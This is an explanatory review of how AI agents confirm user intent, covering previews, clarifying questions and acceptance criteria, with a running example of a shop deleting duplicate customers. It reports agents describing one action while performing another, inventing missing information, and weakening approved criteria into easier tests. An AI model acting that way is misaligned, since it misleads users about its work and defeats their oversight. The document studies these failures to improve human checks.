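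*SQLucid* (2024) addresses the difficulty with repairs by letting users edit the explanation itself. If a step is wrong, the user rewrites it in ordinary language and the system regenerates that part of the query. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, 30 people who tried it completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 67% for an older step-by-step tool and 56% for a dialogue tool. Two of the aids in the negative study were modeled on these other tools. SQLucid's developers ran this comparison, and *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* notes that earlier tools had also shown promising results in their own evaluations before they were used on harder errors.

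Even an exact description of the action can fail to expose a misunderstanding if the user doesn't see what is wrong with it. Ipeirotis and Zheng gave 12 tasks to 20 people who knew SQL. Half wrote their own queries, and half asked a tool based on GPT-4o, which showed them an editable query to check before they ran it. Those with the tool took 31% less time per query but got 46% right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. With so few people, the gap in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks from 18 points to 14 if one session in which the tool kept timing out is excluded.

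Most of the wrong queries ran without an error and returned a plausible table. In the 11 sessions with usable audio, people's positive remarks as they worked didn't reliably predict a right answer. People who could read the query could see everything it did, so they probably just didn't notice the mistakes. A plain-language preview would be easier to read than SQL, but the person making the request would still have to compare it with what they had in mind.

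### When the AI rewrites the request

Some systems restate a request only to improve the model's answer, without showing the user the new wording. Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older models behind ChatGPT. Participants wrote messages, and the model assigned each one to one of 24 categories of intent, such as "factual queries" or "data processing". Participants agreed with GPT-3.5's category about 75% of the time and with GPT-4's about 90% of the time.

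High agreement about a request's category does little to reveal misreadings. The shop owner's request would probably count as data processing, and the owner would accept that label whether the agent matched customers by name or by address. Like a paraphrase, a category this broad is a poor check because it fits both readings.

The model then rewrote each message using a template for its category. The data-processing template starts "Assist me in processing and analyzing", so it would lengthen the shop's request but leave "duplicate" unchanged. Participants saw two answers, one to their own wording and one to the rewritten version, without knowing which was which. They preferred the answer to their own wording 56.6% of the time with GPT-3.5, which was statistically significant, and 53.5% with GPT-4, which was not. The analysis covered only messages whose category the participant had confirmed,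 so rewriting didn't help even when the intent was correctly recognised.

Since participants never judged the rewritten messages, the study can't show whether they would have corrected a bad one. It does give a reason to show users any rewritten request before the agent acts on it. An agent that silently changed "delete duplicate customers" to "delete customers with repeated names" would decide what counts as a duplicate before the owner could.

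### When an agent's words and actions differ

A preview is useful only if the agent then does what it described. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents that planned trips, filled a shopping cart, processed documents, edited images and played a video game. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it had carried out. In one case the agent listed a click on July 4th as the start date for a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected, so a user who read only the list would have approved the wrong date.

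An agent can also restate a task correctly and then fail to act on it. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples that began by restating the task. They then changed the task partway through a simulated household chore. In one example, the model correctly restated that it should put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the old task required. The researchers set up this conflict deliberately, so the example doesn't show how often larger agents do the same.

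Software can narrow the gap between what an agent says it will do and what it does by producing the preview from the pending action. A booking site could display the date from the form the agent is about to submit. For a shop owner deleting records, a program could run the agent's matching rule, list the rows it selects, and delete only those rows once the owner agrees. The owner would then be approving the actual deletions, even if the agent's summary of them was wrong.

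Zhou and colleagues also tested when to ask for confirmation. They had 48 people supervise simulated agents on three kinds of task, including shopping, where the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item. Each person tried both confirming at points during the work and confirming only at the end. Confirming during the work cut the time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it.

The system chose when to ask for confirmation by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to find an error later and redo the work. In Zhou and colleagues' worked example, an agent has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Multiplying these gives about a 0.32 probability that all five succeed. After the user confirms step 1, the system asks again after steps 2, 3 and 5. Steps 4 and 5 share a check because they are fairly reliable.

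This calculation assumes there are no errors before the first step, so it doesn't include confirming the interpretation with the user. An agent that took "duplicate" to mean "same name" could carry out each step of its plan perfectly. The owner might catch the misreading at the first check, but by then the agent may have deleted something. Zhou and colleagues' results support pausing during long tasks, where errors spread from step to step, but they don't measure the benefit of restating the request at the start.

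### Would it be better to ask?

The agent could instead ask, "Should I match customers by name or by address?" Answering this is easier for the owner than checking a restatement, because the question names both options. With a restatement, the owner has to think of the alternative, and may be in the habit of approving whatever the agent proposes. But the agent can ask the question only if it has noticed that there are two ways to match customers.

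Recent benchmarks suggest that agents often fail to ask. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps, where the agent has to get information or approval from the user. Some requests leave out a choice, such as which of two notes to attach to an email. Others are impossible as worded, or require the agent to check with the user under certain conditions, such as a price increase. A language model plays the user and reveals the missing information only if the agent asks.

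The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, asked all the necessary questions and completed the task in 48.6% of cases. GPT-5.5 did both in 41.8%. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the missing information at the start, it completed 78.1% of tasks, although this standard is slightly easier because it doesn't require asking the right questions. On failed tasks, the agents had asked only 37–40% of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they asked were unnecessary.

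Chen and colleagues describe several ways the agents failed. Some never detected the problem, and others detected it but made up the missing information. Some asked questions too vague for the user to answer usefully, and others got a good answer but then dropped an earlier part of the request. A restatement after the user's reply might expose this last failure, for example if the agent described an order that left out something the user had asked for.

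Coding agents scored much higher in *ClarEval*, which removed or blurred information in 750 programming problems to produce 2,250 ambiguous versions. GPT5-Coder, the best of eleven agents at this, asked about 66% of the missing technical conditions in its first reply and recovered 95% over a whole conversation. Small differences between models may be unreliable, because some of the gaps ClarEval describes don't match its own scores. The setting was also easier, because the agents had one short problem and were there to ask questions, while the agents in AppWorld-UL had to explore several apps and might discover the ambiguity only halfway through.

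Agents seem least inclined to ask when the next step looks obvious. In another experiment, Liu, Lin and colleagues replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through a task and told them they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol carried on without asking in 94.6% of its responses on a simulated shopping site and 81.3% of those in a simulated household. In household situations where the earlier steps suggested what to do next, it carried on 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% where there was still a choice to make. Users wouldn't type "xxxx", but a table with three rows named Ana Silva could similarly make the next step look obvious.

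An agent that doesn't think to ask a question can still produce a restatement if the software always requires one, which is the main advantage of restatements over questions. The agent can write down "same name", or list the records it would delete, without suspecting that "same name" is wrong. Previews and translations of the code have this advantage because they cover whatever the agent plans to do. A list of assumptions is less reliable here, because an agent that considers "same name" the only possible meaning may not think of it as an assumption.

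Asking a question works better than previewing the plan when the missing information wouldn't appear in the plan. In one AppWorld-UL task, the user's brother asked the user to buy several things for him and sent the money. An accurate preview would list everything he asked for, and the user would probably approve it. But the money doesn't match the total price, because the brother forgot to mention a paper shredder. An agent that compares the two amounts can ask about the difference, and the user can check with the brother before the agent places the order.

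## Do users notice errors in the criteria they approve?

An agent that writes "I will match customers by name" has exposed its misreading, but the shop's owner still has to notice the error. Noticing is the second factor in the catch rate. To measure it, researchers need to know a document's errors in advance, so they usually plant them and check whether readers report them.

### Errors planted in AI-written plans

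Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment. They planted errors in AI-written plans and tested whether cognitive forcing functions helped people find them. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a decision before they can continue. Medicine has long used them, for instance by requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

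The researchers recruited 214 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person did five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Every task followed the same steps:

1. The participant read the task and its source material, then clicked a button to see the AI's plan and a finished draft that followed it.
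2. They rated how ready the plan and draft were for use.
3. They completed their group's forcing function, if it had one.
4. They rated readiness again and wrote feedback, including any problems they had found.

Three of the five plans contained an error. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the draft.

There were four groups:

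| Group | People | What they did before giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer |
| What-if | 50 | Picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question |
| Control | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |

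For the shop, the assumptions question might be what the agent assumes by planning to keep one record per name. The agent assumes that no two customers share a name, which the owner knows is false.

Ghosh and colleagues measured over-reliance, which meant accepting a plan or draft that contained an error, and under-reliance, which meant rejecting one that didn't. Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008). The reported effect size corresponds to a gap of at most 19 percentage points. The test treats 285 judgements as independent although only 95 people made them, so it somewhat overstates the certainty.

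No other difference in over-reliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions and control groups. Designers most need that comparison because it would show whether adding the question helps. Under-reliance was also lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the control group, but those differences were not significant. Overall, participants were less accurate on tasks with errors than on tasks without them.

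A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, is hard to interpret. Its accuracy figures are 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both questions, 52% for the control group and 58% for what-if. This order is the reverse of that in the main results, as is the finding that accuracy was higher on tasks with errors. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the analysis as consistent with their main results, so the percentages may be for wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, the accuracies would be 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, and people who just clicked "Proceed" would have judged about half of the tasks correctly. That still wouldn't explain why the p-value for the difference between the assumptions and control groups is 0.002 in one place and 0.33 in another. The second figure is corrected for multiple comparisons, but this wouldn't normally make so large a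 difference.

The assumptions question didn't seem to add much mental effort, since the groups reported similar cognitive load. Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, yet the combination didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. So users' preferences may be a poor guide to which check works.

In separate interviews, Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 people do some of the same tasks. Five went to the draft first, four started with the plan, and three used the plan mainly for reference. The forcing questions prompted people to return to steps they had skipped. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they returned to a step in the plan and realised that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source material.

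The participants reviewed plans for writing tasks, which describe how the AI will do the work, whereas acceptance criteria describe what the result must satisfy. They also had a finished draft, which users don't have when they approve criteria before the work starts, and they could earn a bonus for good feedback. They compared each plan with a task the researchers had written down. The shop's owner has to compare the criteria with an intention that may not be written anywhere, although the owner knows it better than anyone else.

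According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on AI suggestions when a forcing function made them consider why a suggestion might be wrong than when they only received an explanation. The most effective forcing functions were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

### What requirements inspections can find

Software engineers studied this problem long before AI wrote specifications. In a requirements inspection, several reviewers independently search a requirements document for faults, then meet to collect their findings. According to Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, reviewers usually read either without a set method (ad hoc) or with a checklist.

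In the 1990s, Adam Porter and colleagues compared ad hoc reading and checklists with a third method, in which each reviewer followed a procedure for finding one class of defect. They called these procedures scenarios, which are unrelated to Given-When-Then scenarios. Reviewers with scenarios were better at finding the defects their procedures targeted and no worse at finding others. Reviewers with a checklist did no better than those who read ad hoc.

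Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with professional developers. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) also repeated it independently, in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, and their results partly differed from the original, so the advantage of scenarios is less certain than the first experiment suggests.

If the advantage is real, a general reminder to check that the criteria are complete and correct would do little to help the shop's owner. A targeted procedure might help more. For any rule that deletes records, the owner could try to think of two different people the rule would treat as one. Like the assumptions question, this procedure specifies where to look and what to look for.

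Some errors are visible only to readers with the right knowledge. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a small pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification without knowing that it contained planted errors. All three objected to a monitoring feature that raised ethical concerns. Only the programmer noticed a security flaw, and nobody explicitly identified a contradiction about whether the system would process data in real time or in batches. Three people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the pattern is plausible and suggests that the shop's owner could judge a rule about customers more easily than one about database keys.

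An inspection, like Kiro's check of requirements, can miss a misreading such as "same name", because the rule has no internal fault. The inspection experiments are therefore better evidence of how to direct a reader's attention than of how many misreadings a user would notice.

### How closely developers read

Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only partially or handed the review to other agents, for example by asking a model to find gaps. A few tool users and some tool builders read every specification in full. They typically worked in organisations where product managers, senior engineers and others reviewed specifications together, so reading in full may depend as much on the workplace as on the person.

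It can be sensible to read only part of a specification. One participant noted that some parts matter more than others, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria express the user's intent, while much of the rest is context for the agent. A developer who reads only those three parts may still notice that the agent has misunderstood the request.

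Agarwal and colleagues argue that handing the review to another agent removes the one point at which a person decides what the system should do. Using an AI to assist a human reviewer is less drastic, but it can also make the reviewer perform worse. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering undergraduates to inspect the requirements for two video games, one with ChatGPT's help and one without. Each document had about 40 requirements, and about half contained a "smell", meaning wording that may signal a problem, such as a vague pronoun or a number that conflicts with another requirement.

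The students identified smells less accurately with ChatGPT than without it, and using it did not significantly change how long they took. Students generally did better in their second inspection, but improved less if they had started with ChatGPT. They were novices using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models, and a smell is not the same as a misreading. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that adding an AI reviewer makes a human reviewer more effective.

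Developers eventually notice many of an agent's misreadings. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason they gave for intervening in an agent's work, cited by 65%, was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. The survey doesn't show how many had approved a plan or specification beforehand, so these interventions don't necessarily mean that developers missed an error at approval. Of all respondents, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Those who had intervened over a misunderstanding were more likely to want this than those who hadn't (66% compared with 40%).

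Wu and colleagues also asked how closely developers look at actions before approving them. The seven types of action included running destructive commands, reading secret files and using the internet. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A developer who reads code carefully may therefore pay little attention to other things the agent asks them to approve.

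Approving an action differs from approving criteria, however. A developer can reasonably allow low-risk commands without studying each one, but a user approving criteria has to judge whether the agent has understood the request, which only the user can do. Users might read criteria more carefully because they may need to approve them only once, whereas requests for actions may arrive many times during a task. Or they might read criteria less carefully because they are longer. The survey can't settle this because it relies on developers' self-reports and its sample isn't representative. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, incomplete answers and responses that seemed rushed or automated.

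Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. A warning above the "Approve" button that agents make mistakes may therefore achieve little.

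### Making errors easier to notice

Designers could show users fewer criteria, list the assumptions first, add concrete examples, highlight changes, or ask users to predict a result. The evidence for these remedies varies, and none of the studies above tested them on misread acceptance criteria.

A participant in Agarwal and colleagues' study described long agent-written specifications as hard to read and human attention as the bottleneck. A shorter list of criteria might help users notice errors, but it could also omit the criterion that exposes the agent's misreading. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 criteria expose 80% of misreadings and the user notices half of those, or 40% of all misreadings. If a shorter list exposes only 60%, the user must notice more than two-thirds of those to catch more misreadings overall. The safest details to cut are those the user can't judge, such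 as the names of files and classes.

Clear labels may help users find an error even if the document isn't much shorter. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied requests for interactive charts that explore hypothetical business decisions. One of their sample questions is which changes would keep more customers if salary can't be changed. A chart that let the user change salary would look normal, but an empty "constraints" field in the specification might reveal that the AI hadn't recorded the restriction.

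Gathani and colleagues tested three models on 405 questions whose intended meaning people had written down. When the models generated interfaces directly, many of the working interfaces misrepresented the question. When the models wrote specifications instead, 52.42% were correct at first and 80.42% after repairs aimed at particular kinds of error. The specifications' named fields made errors easier to locate and repair, but the researchers didn't test whether ordinary users would notice them.

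Ghosh and colleagues' results offer some support for drawing users' attention to an AI's assumptions, but their participants had to work out those assumptions themselves, which takes more thought than reading a ready-made list. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that explanations alone can fail to reduce over-reliance and may even increase it, because people take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. A list of assumptions might have the same effect.

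In the experiment, a model had prepared questions for every step of each plan, including steps nobody had flagged as doubtful. An agent could do the same for the shop, and so ask the owner about matching by name even if it had no doubts about it. The question would be less useful if its options were poor, though the owner could still write a different answer.

**Concrete examples** have the strongest support of the five, mainly because judging proposed results helped the programmers in the TiCoder study so much. But the researchers chose those examples to reveal the bugs, and an agent might choose less well. The shop's owner could not detect the misreading from an example about two customers with different names.

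Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing changes to acceptance criteria as a "diff", which marks additions and removals, but they didn't test this. In the survey, developers who inspected code diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secret files. Diffs may have given them something specific to check, or careful developers may have been more likely to use diffs.

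A diff is most useful after the user has read an earlier version. If the owner asks the agent to match by address instead of name, a diff would show whether the agent also changed the rule about the mailing list. A diff can't help with a first draft, where everything is new, and it may distract the user from an error in an unchanged line.

Before showing its own answer, the agent could ask the owner how many customers should remain from the three records. If the owner says two and the agent's rule leaves one, software can detect the mismatch. This could catch misreadings even if the owner would have skimmed past the rule.

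The TiCoder study suggests a drawback to asking users for predictions, since programmers made more mistakes when they had to supply a result than when they only had to judge one. A wrong prediction could make the agent change a correct rule, so the agent should ask about the mismatch instead of automatically following the prediction. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the group that answered a what-if question also had to imagine an outcome, and it had the highest over-reliance. But those participants had already seen the plan and draft, and nobody compared their answers with the AI's result, so this is only weak evidence against asking for predictions.

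The errors a prediction can reveal also depend on what the agent asks the owner to predict. If the owner predicts that two customers will remain, that number reveals the "same name" misreading but not whether ana@x.org should stay subscribed. Asking for the complete rows would cover both but require more work from the owner.

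## Can users say what they want before seeing a result?

People often don't know what they want until they see something they dislike, so they may not notice that a criterion is wrong when they agree to it. Asking first may then give the agent a precise description of something the user doesn't want. The shop's owner might agree that records with the same email address belong to one customer, without thinking of couples who share an address, and then find that the cleaned table has merged a couple into one person.

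### "I'll know it when I see it"

Software engineers shorten "I'll know it when I see it" to IKIWISI. *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (Boehm, 2000) contrasts it with an older approach in which requirements came before design, cost estimation, planning and programming, and had to be complete, consistent, traceable and testable. A specification can meet all four conditions and still describe something the user turns out not to want. In *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a chapter of a requirements textbook, an analyst asks a buyer what she needs from a new system for tracking chemicals. The buyer can't describe it but says she will know it when she sees it, so the developers have to guess.

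Engineers call the older approach waterfall development because each phase flows into the next. By the late 1980s it had many critics. Boehm's article on his alternative, the spiral model, opens with slogans from the debate, including "The waterfall model is dead" and the reply "No, it isn't, but it should be." He also cites a 1987 report by a Defense Science Board task force, which expressed concern that traditional models discouraged prototyping.

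Kiro's sequence of requirements, design and tasks looks a lot like waterfall development. But an agent may finish a feature the same day, while users of a large waterfall project could wait years to see a result. The old criticism of waterfall therefore matters less when the agent's work is quick and easy to redo.

### What changed when people graded outputs

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people's criteria changing as they looked at results, and named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. Nine people with experience building products on language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud.

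GPT-3.5 had listed up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets, and had been told not to extract hashtags. Participants chose criteria for a good list, usually starting from a model's suggestions, and marked individual lists as good or bad. EvalGen used these marks to select checks, and participants could then revise their criteria and start again.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted only most entities to be proper nouns. Participants also interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted Nike left out of the list, while another wanted it included without the symbol. A third said, "I think it's hard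 to know until you see it."

Two participants graded outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this very useful. One said grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. A third participant, who had chosen criteria first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples beforehand.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour. The study observed nine people for one session each, which is too little to establish that this is always so. Most of them worked on a task the researchers supplied, so they may have started with no particular wishes about it. A participant who relaxes a criterion from "all" to "most" may also just be lowering the standard to suit a weak model.

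The study also contains some evidence for asking users first. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the model's suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. They typically removed some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own.

### How often do coding requests change?

In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. GPT-5 mini labelled each of the 74,998 messages by purpose. Only 5.86% asked for something new, while 24.84% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code and 7.21% redirected the assistant when its code ran but wasn't what the developer intended. The researchers conclude that developers specify their tasks as they go instead of describing them fully at the start.

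The 5.86% figure makes the contrast look larger than it is. If a developer writes one complete request and then asks for nine small changes, only 10% of the messages are new requests. Developers did put a good deal into their opening messages, which averaged 1,003 characters, compared with 499 for later ones. Some adjustments corrected the assistant or responded to events elsewhere, such as a new field on the server, so they don't necessarily show that the developer's wishes had changed. The sample also leans towards personal projects and leaves out command-line agents like Claude Code, which users tend to give larger tasks.

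*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) comes closer to separating additions from changes of mind. The researchers turned real coding sessions into test tasks and traced each requirement to the messages that supported it. In 87.6% of tasks, at least one supporting message came after the opening one. For 34 tasks that ran over several sessions, they classified what the later sessions contributed. Of these contributions, 36.8% were new behaviours or outcomes, 27.6% were changes to an earlier requirement, and 18.4% were clarifications. Criteria fixed in the first session would have missed the new behaviours, but would have been wrong only where the developer later changed a requirement. Tasks that take several sessions probably involve more changes than most.

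Developers seem to abandon their whole goal less often. Baumann and colleagues classified the sessions in SWE-chat, separating "mind changers", who redirect the goal midway, from "vague requesters", who leave decisions to the agent. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions, in which developers leave the coding to the agent, and 8.0% of other sessions.

### Wishes too obvious to mention

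Users may also leave out a criterion because they consider it too obvious to say. The shop's owner has always wanted people who unsubscribe to stay unsubscribed, and would say so at once if asked. The owner only needs a reminder, which a question or a scenario can provide before any work starts. If the agent asked about couples who share an address, though, the owner might need to think first, or to see how many there are.

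An agent might also infer an obvious wish that the user hasn't stated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests with unstated requirements, using a language model to simulate an iPhone. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. The sound is in stereo and the balance is skewed to one side, so the agent also has to combine the channels and centre the balance. The user mentions neither setting, but the agent can find both if it looks.

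To pass a scenario, an agent had to meet every requirement. These were the best results:

| What the agent had to infer | Best model | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated goals | GPT-5.2-pro | 51.4% |
| Limits on irreversible actions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.0% |
| Privacy and security | GPT-5.2-pro | 47.8% |
| Accessibility needs | GPT-5 | 48.5% |
| All scenarios | GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% |

GPT-5.2-pro did better on individual requirements, meeting an average of 72.7% per scenario. Partial failures often happened because agents acted on what they first saw without looking for more information. In the shop, an attentive agent would find the clue it needs in the table's mailing-list column.

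The scores don't measure how often agents miss obvious wishes in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Newer models have since replaced those they tested. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. An agent that could ask about unsubscriptions would only need to suspect that they matter.

### Building a rough version first

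When users don't yet know what they want, the traditional remedy is a prototype, and coding agents have made prototypes easier to build. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who starts interface work with "woefully" underspecified requests. The developer watches the page change in the browser and asks for further changes, often without knowing how it should look. Sometimes the agent builds something interesting that the developer hadn't thought of. Another developer tried three implementations of the same thing in a day.

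These accounts come from people who like working this way, so they don't show how often a prototype leads to a better result. A prototype also contains the agent's guesses, and a user who likes the look of it may accept them without noticing. The shop's equivalent of a prototype is a trial run on a copy of the table, where the owner would find the merged couple only by looking at the right row.

Users can sometimes find out what they want without a working version. Working on a specification helped some of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees do this. But a layout or a colour scheme is hard to judge from a description.

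### Agreeing on one step at a time

A user can also commit gradually. Boehm (2000) compares the spiral model of software development to stud poker, in which players see more cards between rounds of betting. Similarly, the shop's owner could first agree on which records to group, look at the groups, and then decide how to merge them. The owner would see the couple's records together before the agent changed either one.

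The evidence on working in steps is mixed. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and colleagues, who found that working with an agent incrementally often gave better results than delegating a whole task at once. By contrast, *SWE-Clar* (2026) reports an advantage for settling everything first. In one version of its experiment, coding agents asked a client all their questions before they started coding. In the other, they could alternate between asking and coding. Two models each attempted 100 tasks both ways:

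| | Passed only when all questions came first | Passed only when questions continued during coding |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 30 tasks | 7 tasks |
| The other model | 29 tasks | 3 tasks |

The researchers suggest that agents confuse old assumptions with current requirements when answers arrive during the work. Late criteria can therefore cause errors even when the user knows exactly what they want. The researchers recommend that agents record each change and update their plans and checks to match.

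*SWE-Clar* is weaker evidence about users who don't know what they want. A benchmark needs a fixed grading standard, so the client in *SWE-Clar* presumably didn't discover new requirements by looking at the software. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares users who give every requirement at the start with users who add them in stages, but both end with the same requirements. Neither benchmark can measure the main benefit of working in steps, which is that users may ask for something different after seeing the result of the first step.

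### Having the agent propose edge cases

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's questions could draw out preferences that people would fail to write down. The researchers recruited 388 people and assigned each person one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. For up to five minutes, some participants wrote a description of their preferences, while others answered GPT-4, which gave them edge cases to judge, yes-or-no questions or open questions, depending on the group. A few groups judged articles from an existing collection instead.

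Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated how likely each person was to say yes, based on what they had told it. The researchers measured the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer, and how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes.

GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish this for stealing bread. For email addresses, only asking about edge cases significantly improved on predictions made without any information about the person.

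Participants also rated mental demand from 1 to 7, and generally found answering GPT-4 less demanding than writing a description, especially when it gave them edge cases or yes-or-no questions. An agent that proposes cases may therefore get more information from its user with less effort on the user's part.

People also overestimated how well they had described their views. Those who described their taste in articles rated their coverage of it at 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward. Among those who described their views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". The written rule was probably narrower than the one the participant already held, and the example revealed the difference.

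This is a good answer to the IKIWISI ("I'll know it when I see it") problem, because participants found gaps in their criteria by looking at invented cases before anyone had built anything. Talking to GPT-4 also did not appear to change what people wanted, since their later judgements resembled those of people who had written descriptions instead.

The topics were much simpler than most agent tasks, and each group had only 19 to 31 people. As with drafted scenarios, a model may miss cases that depend on one shop's habits.

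### Learning from past corrections

Users who have corrected an agent once would like not to do it again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAsset*, present a system that turns corrections into standing requirements:

1. It compares the agent's work before and after each correction.
2. It infers what the user expects and writes this as a requirement that it can check, with an explanation of when and why it applies.
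3. When a new task arrives, it selects the requirements that seem relevant and gives them to the agent.
4. Before the agent replies, it checks the work and has the agent fix anything that falls short.

The comparison in step 1 matters because users often point out a problem without saying what they want. Of the 331 corrective or clarifying messages in the researchers' sample from SWE-chat, 135 did this. For example, the shop's owner might ask only, "Why did Ana get our newsletter?" The agent's repair is then evidence of what the owner expected.

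Liu and colleagues tested agents on repeats of earlier tasks and on new but related ones. These are some of the scores for GPT-6 Luna, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | No history | Full record of past sessions | LiveAsset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same research and reporting tasks again | 0.218 | 0.801 | 0.925 |
| Related workplace tasks (PAST-Bench) | 0.641 | 0.933 | 0.956 |
| Related procedures (SkillEvolBench) | 0.815 | 0.857 | 0.861 |

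Much of the benefit came from giving the agent its past sessions to read. LiveAsset added little beyond that on the related tasks, and with another model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the full record scored higher than LiveAsset on PAST-Bench (0.957 compared with 0.866). A language model played the users and had access to the grading criteria when it wrote its corrections, whereas real users would miss some problems and mention others in passing.

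A standing requirement can also be wrong for a new task. For example, someone who has unsubscribed from the shop's newsletter still needs receipts. The explanations help the system judge when a requirement applies. Without them, the share of requirements met on the repeated tasks fell by 3.4 to 13.7 percentage points.

Corrections can't prevent the first mistake. If the owner has never complained about a lost unsubscription, the agent has no correction to learn from, and by the time the owner complains, somebody has already received an unwanted newsletter.

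### When is it too late to add a criterion?

Users can state their criteria late with little harm when they can see the result before anyone relies on it and can easily have it changed. This is usually true of a page layout, a chart, a draft letter or code that hasn't yet gone live. The main drawback is rework, which for a small change may take less effort than answering questions beforehand.

Deletions, payments and sent messages are different because they take effect before the user sees the result. If the agent merges the couple's records in the real table, the owner may be able to restore a backup, but that could erase orders placed since the backup was made. A payment may be recoverable only if the recipient cooperates, and nobody can take back an email that someone has read. An agent's judgment is not enough protection, since even the best model in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test failed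 half of the scenarios about irreversible actions.

Some damage also takes a while to appear. After the merge, ana@x.org looks like any other subscriber, so the owner may not learn of the mistake until the next newsletter goes out and Ana complains, even though it would have been easy to undo on the first day.

An agent can often try an irreversible task on a copy of the data first, so that the user can see the result and revise the criteria as often as necessary before the agent changes the original. A payment is harder to rehearse, but most users can state its payee, amount and date, which are the main criteria, without seeing a result.

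## Do approved criteria govern the work and its final checks?

Suppose the shop's owner has approved a correct criterion: no two customers may share an email address, ignoring capitalization. An approval gate can make the agent wait for that approval, but it doesn't control what the agent does afterwards. The agent may turn the criterion into a weaker test, ignore it while working, or keep following it after the owner changes their mind.

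### From a criterion to a weaker test

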